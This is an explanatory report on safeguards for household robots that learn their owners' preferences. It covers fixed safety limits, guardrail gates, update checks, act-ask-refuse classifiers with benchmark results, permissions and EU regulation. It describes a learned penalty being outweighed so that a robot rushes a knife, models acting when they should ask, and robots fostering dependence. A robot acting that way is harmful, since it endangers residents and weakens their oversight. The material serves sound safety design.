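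In a larger simulated test, CarryOn had to correct its record after someone moved an object. It added the new location and removed the old one in 153 of 176 trials, or 87%. It then went to the right place in 168 of 176 follow-up requests, so an imperfect record didn't always lead to a mistake. None of these tests lasted for weeks, and over that time a profile could fill up with outdated entries.

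### When residents disagree

A robot that treats everyone's feedback as coming from one person will learn a preference that may match nobody's. Suppose the careful and the hurried owner from the first section live together, and the robot averages their weights. If both give equal amounts of feedback, each centimetre from the laptop is worth 0.06 points. The detour then scores −2.1 and the direct route −2.4, so the robot always takes the detour and the hurried resident has to wait. If the hurried resident gives three times as much feedback, for example because they are home more, the value falls to 0.04 points and the robot always takes the direct route.

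Separate profiles prevent this, as long as the robot knows who is speaking. In CarryOn's packing test, two users had different habits and lived in different places, and the robot had to pack for one of them. With both profiles stored, it chose 16 of 18 steps correctly. The two errors don't necessarily mean it confused the users, since it can also misidentify an object or leave out a step.

CarryOn applies the profile of whoever makes the request. This works when the result affects only that person, as with a sandwich, but not when it affects someone else. If the hurried resident asks for coffee, the robot will carry the mug 10 cm from the careful resident's laptop, even though the careful resident wanted the mug kept well away.

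The robot could add up both residents' scores. The careful resident prefers the detour by 1.5 points and the hurried one prefers the direct route by 0.9, so the detour wins. But the noisily rational model can't separate how much people care from how consistently they answer. If the hurried resident answers twice as consistently as the careful one, a robot that assumes the same β for both will double the hurried resident's weights, turning the 0.9 points into 1.8, and the direct route wins. It would probably be better to let residents agree on rules for shared spaces and each other's belongings, and to use personal profiles for the rest. The household would still have to decide who may change those rules.

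The home studies with families mostly avoided such conflicts by giving each household a single spreadsheet or plan. But some wishes in these plans concerned other people. In *Designing Robots for Families*, one family's robot reminded the children to consider doing their homework separately. If a robot stores this as the family's preference, it has no record of whether the children agreed.

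## What safeguards does a personalised household robot need?

Suppose the hurried resident teaches the robot to bring kitchen knives to the table quickly. The robot may learn this preference perfectly and still endanger everyone in the room, so better teaching wouldn't remove the danger. The robot needs limits that no lesson can change. It also needs ways to catch lessons that it learned incorrectly or that someone had no right to give.

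### Harm from a lesson the robot has learned correctly

A safety layer is a set of limits on behaviour that the robot keeps apart from its learned preferences. The robot considers only the trajectories that meet every limit, and chooses the one with the highest learned reward:

choose the τ with the highest R(τ), provided that g₁(τ) ≤ c₁, g₂(τ) ≤ c₂, and so on

Each g measures something hazardous about a trajectory, such as its top speed with an exposed blade, and each c is the highest value the manufacturer allows for that measure. Teaching changes R but never g or c.

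A designer might try to get the same result by adding a safety penalty to the reward function. Suppose the robot has to carry a knife 3 metres, and loses 10 points if it goes faster than 0.5 metres per second. After a few lessons it also loses 1 point for every second the trip takes, and after many lessons this rises to 4 points per second.

| Speed | Time | Score after a few lessons | Score after many lessons |
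|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 12 s | −12 | −48 |
| 0.5 m/s | 6 s | **−6** | −24 |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 s | −12 | **−18** |

At first the penalty works, and the robot chooses 0.5 metres per second. Once the robot loses more than 2.5 points for each second, the time saved outweighs the penalty and it rushes across the kitchen with the knife. Avaei and colleagues' collision penalty had the same weakness. Making 0.5 metres per second a limit instead of a penalty rules out the fastest trip, however many lessons the robot receives. The robot still follows the owner's wish as far as the limit allows, by choosing 0.5 metres per second over 0.25.

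Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for this kind of separation in robots that run on large general-purpose models. Training such a model to follow people's preferences improves its typical behaviour, but doesn't stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. The training data also contain few catastrophes, so the model can learn little about the worst ones. They therefore want every plan and command to pass through separate software that the model can't bypass.

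Their design has two checkpoints. A "decision gate" reviews the plan before the robot moves, and would reject one that put a soft toy on a hot stove. An "action gate" adjusts or blocks movements as they happen. The robot needs both because collision-prevention software can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision.

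The gates also have to work together. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop where it was, still holding the pan. In their design, the robot would keep 1 metre away from the child instead of 0.3 metres, slow down, and put the pan on a counter further away. It would give up the plan or ask for help only if it couldn't keep that distance.

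Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, and their argument relies on a thought experiment about the child and the pan. They also acknowledge that the gates may be less independent than they look. If the planner and the decision gate both use models trained on similar data, both may make the same mistake. The limit on carrying knives has a similar weakness, because it applies only if the robot recognises the knife. A robot could treat every unidentified object as sharp, but it would then carry some harmless objects, such as spoons, more slowly than necessary.

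### When a limit overrules a reasonable choice

Fixed safety limits can deny disabled people choices that others make for themselves at every meal. A rule that keeps cutlery at least 30 cm from people's faces would be sensible for a robot that sets the table, but it would make a feeding robot useless. The man in Nanavati and colleagues' trial needed to choose how close the fork came to his mouth, and one of the care recipients interviewed for FEAST wanted the robot to feed them as fast as it could.

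Andriella and colleagues discuss a related conflict between a person's needs and their preferences. In their example, a robot has to decide whether to let someone with diabetes eat a lot of ice lollies. They warn that users will feel controlled by a robot that keeps overriding their wishes, and will stop trusting it. They recommend that designers settle such cases beforehand with users, specialists and ethicists, but don't say whether needs or preferences should take priority.

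The objection is much stronger against limits that protect only the owner than against those that protect other people. People who feed themselves are free to eat quickly, and someone who needs a robot to hold the fork shouldn't lose that freedom. But a resident who has the robot carry knives at 1.5 metres per second also puts everyone else in the kitchen at risk.

The safety layer could allow for this difference. Everyday teaching would never change a limit, but owners could change one that protects only themselves through a separate, deliberate procedure. They might first try the new setting with an occupational therapist. The change would apply to only one task, such as feeding. The therapist may still disagree with the owner, and if the therapist always makes the final decision, the objection still applies. Owners could make any limit stricter without the procedure, since a robot that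 carries knives more slowly than necessary only wastes time.

### Mistakes that nobody can find or reverse

Limits prevent the worst outcomes, but most of the wrong lessons a robot learns are annoying rather than unsafe, and the owner needs to be able to find them. Andriella and colleagues recommend that people be able to review, change and reset what a personalised robot does, and delete the data it holds about them. They stress that the robot should disclose what it has inferred about them as well as what it has recorded, because people can't dispute a conclusion they don't know about.

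A preference profile in plain words could do this. For each preference, it would show something like the following:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference | Keep hot drinks away from electronics |
| Evidence | Two pushes and the remark "watch the laptop", on 3 March |
| Teacher | The careful resident |
| Where it applies | Living room and study |
| Unconfirmed guess | "Electronics" includes phones |

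The last line matters most because it shows the owner which part of the preference came from the robot's prior, so they can object if the guess is wrong. The second line lets them find the lesson that led to a mistake. A profile still can't guarantee that the owner will understand it, since people misread rules they didn't write.

A robot cannot always undo a correction by subtracting its effect, because later corrections may have been responses to it. Suppose the weight on laptop distance is 1.0. A guest pushes the arm away from the laptop, which raises the weight to 1.5. The owner finds the new detours too long and pushes the arm back, which lowers the weight to 1.0 again. A week later, the owner deletes the guest's push from the profile. If the robot simply subtracts 0.5, the weight falls to 0.5, and the robot carries coffee closer to the laptop than it did before the guest arrived.

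The robot could avoid this by restoring a copy of the profile from before the visit, but it would also lose everything else it learned that week. It would do best to offer both choices and show the owner the route each produces.

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, review research on humanoid robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They want people to be able to pause the robot's learning, restore an earlier state that worked, and lock critical parts such as a tested walking controller. They also report a trend towards storing new learning in small, removable modules instead of changing the main model, which makes a lesson much easier to undo. If the robot has retrained its whole neural network on the owner's feedback, deleting an entry from the profile won't remove its effect on how the robot moves.

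Deletion also matters when the robot gets a new owner. Andriella and colleagues warn that a company might reuse one person's learned model for another user, or make it part of the default settings. The robot would then act on assumptions about somebody else. A reset should therefore delete the learned preferences as well as the recordings, including any copies the company keeps.

### A bad lesson that spreads through the house

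It is better to catch a bad lesson before the robot uses it everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues propose a series of checks that every update must pass before it takes effect. The examples in the table adapt these checks to the mug.

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit the size of each change | One day's pushes can add at most 0.5 to the weight on laptop distance |
| Test the change in simulation | The robot plans trips with the new weight in a virtual copy of the room |
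| Protect skills that matter for safety | The robot still stops when someone touches its arm |
| Compare the change with what people want | The new route matches what the owner asked for |

The first check would help an owner who keeps repeating a push because the robot updates only overnight. The extra pushes would not increase the change, and the owner could decide the next day whether it was enough.

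The third check is there because neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones, which Li and colleagues saw when they trained π0.5 on preferences. An average score could hide such a loss, because a robot may improve overall while forgetting a skill it rarely uses, such as letting go of a knife when someone falls against it. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces this check. They assembled the series of checks from separate lines of research, so nobody has shown that the whole series works on one robot.

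The robot's virtual copy also becomes less accurate as the real robot's joints wear, so a route that looks safe in simulation may not be. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the robot should make smaller changes when its predictions are less certain. After someone replaces its gripper, for example, the robot would accept only small corrections to how it grasps things until it had practised with the new gripper.

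The process could have three stages for the owner. In the first, the robot would preview the new behaviour on a screen. To save time, it could compare the old and new preferences in 20 saved layouts of the room and show only the trips that had changed. If three trips had changed and each animation took ten seconds, the owner would need half a minute to watch them.

The robot would then try the preference for a few days in the room where it was taught, with water in the mug and somebody nearby. It would ask whether to do the same elsewhere only after this trial. An owner who had taught it to scrub the kitchen worktop hard could then say no before it scrubbed the varnished desk the same way.

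A short trial proves little, so it is useful mainly because it limits the damage from mistakes. For example, the robot might spill water on a table instead of coffee on a laptop.

Andriella and colleagues recommend that a robot occasionally test its old assumptions, since otherwise it may never notice that its user has changed. They add that unpredictable behaviour can be especially stressful for autistic children, so the robot should introduce anything new slowly and openly, with help from caregivers or clinicians where appropriate.

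### Acting when the robot should ask or refuse

The rule for when to interrupt the owner helps the robot choose between acting and asking, but it doesn't cover requests that the robot should refuse even if the owner confirms them. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to decide whether a software agent should act, ask or refuse. Before each step the agent takes, the model estimates the probability that each response is the right one.

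If refusing is the most probable response, the agent refuses. Otherwise, the model compares only the other two:

share for acting = P(act) / (P(act) + P(ask))

The agent acts if this share reaches a threshold, and asks if it doesn't. A cautious user can have a high threshold and an easygoing one a low threshold. Neither setting affects refusals, as two invented examples show:

| Proposed action | Act | Ask | Refuse | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.7 |
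|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away the papers beside the bin | 45% | 30% | 25% | Act | Ask |
| Dry a tea towel on a lit hob | 25% | 15% | 60% | Refuse | Refuse |

The share in favour of acting on the papers is 0.45/0.75, or 60%, so whether the robot acts depends on the threshold. The robot never uses the threshold for the tea towel.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the model on agents that worked with office software, including patient records and a password manager. The table compares it with two general-purpose models on 1,436 steps.

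| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response overall | 91% | 73% | 70% |
| Refused when it should have | 93% | 82% | 52% |
| Asked when it should have acted | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| Acted when it should have asked | 5% | 15% | 27% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it had trained on similar steps with the same kind of labels, while the other two models had only instructions. On an email system absent from its training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to four points (85% versus 81%), and it asked a question in 16% of the cases where it should have acted. Unnecessary questions are a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because people who have to confirm everything learn to approve without reading.

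Chen and colleagues also gave the model short notes about the user, such as that they wanted to confirm anything irreversible or had already approved certain routine work. When a note changed the right response, Safety Sentry chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.7. A robot could use the same method to ask a cautious owner before it throws anything away, but an easygoing owner only before it throws away something valuable.

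Safety Sentry can't replace a safety layer, though. Users can't adjust the refusals, but the model still has to recognise what to refuse, and it missed about one case in 14. It also takes about 1.6 seconds to review a step. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would carry a knife almost 80 cm in that time. It is therefore better suited to reviewing a plan than to stopping an arm in motion. Nobody has yet shown that its accuracy in office work carries over to kitchens.

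### Personal facts that change what is safe

Sometimes the robot can't tell what is safe without knowing something about the person. If someone has collapsed, the right response may depend on a medical condition that a camera can't detect. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether AI assistants can combine a visible hazard with a stored personal fact. The assistants saw an edited photograph of a room and could look up notes about the people, pets and belongings in it. Some notes gave different facts about a similar-looking person.

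In 140 cases, a good answer required both kinds of information. An answer succeeded only if it dealt adequately with the hazard, contained no dangerous advice, and used the right person's facts. The table shows how often each model succeeded when it had to decide whether to consult the notes, and when it received them with the photograph.

| Model | Decided whether to look | Received the notes |
|---|---|---|
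| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after PReMind training | 29% | 35% |

GPT-6.1 Sol handled emergencies well in general, responding adequately to 98% of them in a larger set of tests. But it failed most of the combined cases because it seldom used what it could have known about the person, and its success rate rose almost sixfold when it received the notes. A household robot shouldn't have to decide whether to look up a nut allergy before it serves a meal. Its designers can include allergies, medical conditions and similar facts in the planner's input every time.

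Oh and colleagues more than doubled the small model's success rate by rewarding it for consulting the notes when it needed to, citing the right ones and responding to the hazard. But the trained model raised more false alarms about safe requests. The people and their notes were fictional, a language model graded the answers, and the tests did not involve a robot. The researchers also assumed that every stored fact was true. A real profile may list an allergy that a doctor has since ruled out, or omit a new one.

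Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, found that personal memory can also weaken safety in dialogue agents. The evidence doesn't come from robots, but it supports a precaution for them. A robot's safety layer should be able to use the profile to make a limit stricter, for example when someone has a nut allergy, but never to relax one.

### Lessons from the wrong person

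A robot that learns from anyone who touches its arm will learn from guests, toddlers and people who trip over it. Separate profiles, as in CarryOn, keep one resident's preferences from overwriting another's, but the household still has to decide who may add to them. Stopping the robot, redirecting it for the moment and teaching it something lasting are different powers, and a person can have one without the others. A household might divide them like this:

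| Person | Stop the robot | Change the current task | Teach a lasting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | Yes | Yes | Yes, for their own belongings and care |
| Guest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Child | Yes | Simple tasks only | With an adult's approval |
| Person receiving care | Yes | Yes | Yes, including how the robot cares for them |
| Paid caregiver | Yes | Yes | Only with the agreement of the person in their care |
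| Remote operator | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, while failing to stop may do a great deal. The robot also has to stop safely, since freezing while it holds a hot pan is dangerous.

A guest who pushes a mug away from their phone has good reason to, and the robot should comply. But it shouldn't conclude that the owner wants every drink kept away from that end of the table.

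Children will also experiment, and a child who discovers that the robot brings biscuits on request may teach it to bring them every afternoon. But the robot should not ignore children completely, because some preferences are theirs, such as where their toys go or whether the robot may enter their room.

People in care are the hardest case. A caregiver in a hurry may want the robot to feed someone faster than that person likes. The person being fed should normally decide, but someone with dementia may be able to choose how fast to eat but not to manage their medication. Permission should therefore depend on the decision as well as the person. If a caregiver changes a setting, the robot could announce the change before the first bite so the person can object. Andriella and colleagues think that caregivers should be able to review and override what a robot does for vulnerable people. They leave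 open how to protect a vulnerable resident's preferences and data from others in the same home.

To enforce any of this, the robot has to identify who is teaching it, and a push doesn't show who gave it. The robot could recognise faces or voices, but it would have to store biometric data about everyone in the household. A simpler rule is to obey strangers for the moment but learn nothing lasting from them. The owner would sometimes have to confirm a lesson that the robot couldn't attribute to anyone.

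### Help that becomes dependence

A robot can also harm its owner by helping too much. Suppose it sees an owner with weak hands struggling to open jars, and begins to open them without being asked. The owner saves effort, but after a few months they may have lost strength, confidence or the habit of trying. Andriella and colleagues call this the erosion of autonomy. They point out that it can happen without any malfunction, because the robot may be doing exactly what its designers rewarded. If the designers measure success by how quickly chores get done or how readily people accept help, the owner's growing dependence will look like an improvement.

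The owner may be worse off if the robot breaks down or the company withdraws it. Owners can also become emotionally dependent on the robot. Andriella and colleagues cite a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot seal.

They base their account on earlier literature and on debates among 16 experts, and much of the evidence about losing skills comes from other fields, such as education. They also say that there is little research on the long-term effects of personalised robots. The risk is plausible, but nobody knows how common it would be among people whose robots carry mugs and fold laundry.

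Two safeguards are worth adding because they take little effort. Andriella and colleagues suggest that the robot get a person's approval before it starts any kind of help that might reduce their independence. The profile could also list the chores the owner wants to keep doing. A robot that infers preferences from what people do needs such a list, because a person who lets it open one jar on a bad day hasn't asked it to open every jar from then on.

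### What the robot knows and who can see it

A household robot builds a preference profile from months of observation with cameras and microphones. Andriella and colleagues argue that the main threat to privacy is what the robot can work out by combining these observations. For example, a record of every trip to the bathroom might reveal an illness the owner has told nobody about, even though a single trip reveals little.

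The robot can also reveal private information through its behaviour. If it cuts one diner's food into small pieces, everyone at the table learns that this person has trouble swallowing. A spoken medication reminder lets any visitor hear what the owner takes. Visitors themselves never agreed to let the robot record them, and they can't avoid it as they might a fixed camera, because it moves around and may start a conversation.

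To limit these risks, Andriella and colleagues recommend a visible sign whenever the robot records data, sends it or uses what it has stored. People should also be able to choose how much the robot senses in each situation, instead of accepting everything or nothing. An owner might allow the camera in the kitchen but require the microphone to be off in the bedroom. The signs have to be truthful, since people may trust a robot that only appears to protect their privacy.

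In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to be open about the personal data they collect, to collect no more than they need, and to use it only for specified purposes. The law doesn't apply to what people do purely for household purposes, so an owner who uses a robot's camera only inside the home may be exempt, but the company that processes the images is not.

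This distinction matters most for robots with remote operators, such as those Tau Robotics and 1X have put into homes. An operator needs a live view of the table to clear it but seldom needs to see anyone's face, so the robot could blur faces before sending the video. Keeping the video to train the company's models is a second purpose, and a customer who agrees to have the table cleared hasn't thereby agreed to that. GDPR generally wouldn't protect customers in San Francisco, where American law would apply to both companies' robots.

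### What the rules require

The EU's new law on machine safety, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, with no transitional period in which manufacturers can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association. Some older guides give the date as 14 January, which was the date in the regulation's original text before it was corrected, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*.

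The regulation's list of machinery that needs a stricter assessment includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2023), explains that manufacturers can't assess some of the listed machinery themselves, including machines whose safety functions depend on such behaviour. They must use a more thorough procedure, such as an EU type-examination, in which an independent body examines the design.

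The wording concerns learning that performs a safety function. A robot may therefore avoid the stricter procedure if it learns how its owner wants mugs carried while separate software with fixed limits prevents collisions. It probably won't if it learns from experience how close it can safely come to a person. If this reading is right, manufacturers have both legal and technical reasons to keep preferences out of the safety layer. The robot's legal classification also matters a great deal, because the Machinery Regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU product laws cover.

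A robot's safety software could also fall under the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could cover. To reduce the overlap, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended both laws in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with safety standards, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission must write them. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI inside other products won't apply until 2 August 2028.

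The trade union federation industriAll Europe objects that the AI Act's strictest rules no longer apply automatically to machinery. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) describes a partial answer, which is that any new machinery requirements must reflect the Act's main obligations, including risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For a robot that keeps learning, monitoring after sale may matter most, because the robot may behave in its second year in ways the manufacturer never tested.

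The same difficulty applies to technical standards. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, sets international safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile robots that do chores, and ISO has since worked on a revision that covers service robots more broadly. Nguyen and colleagues observe that existing safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour doesn't change after certification. They suggest turning such standards into rules that software can check each time a robot is about to update itself. The closest example they cite is ShieldAgent, a program that checks other software agents against written safety policies. It caught about 90% of violations, so a robot that relied on similar software would still need fixed limits to guard against the violations it missed.
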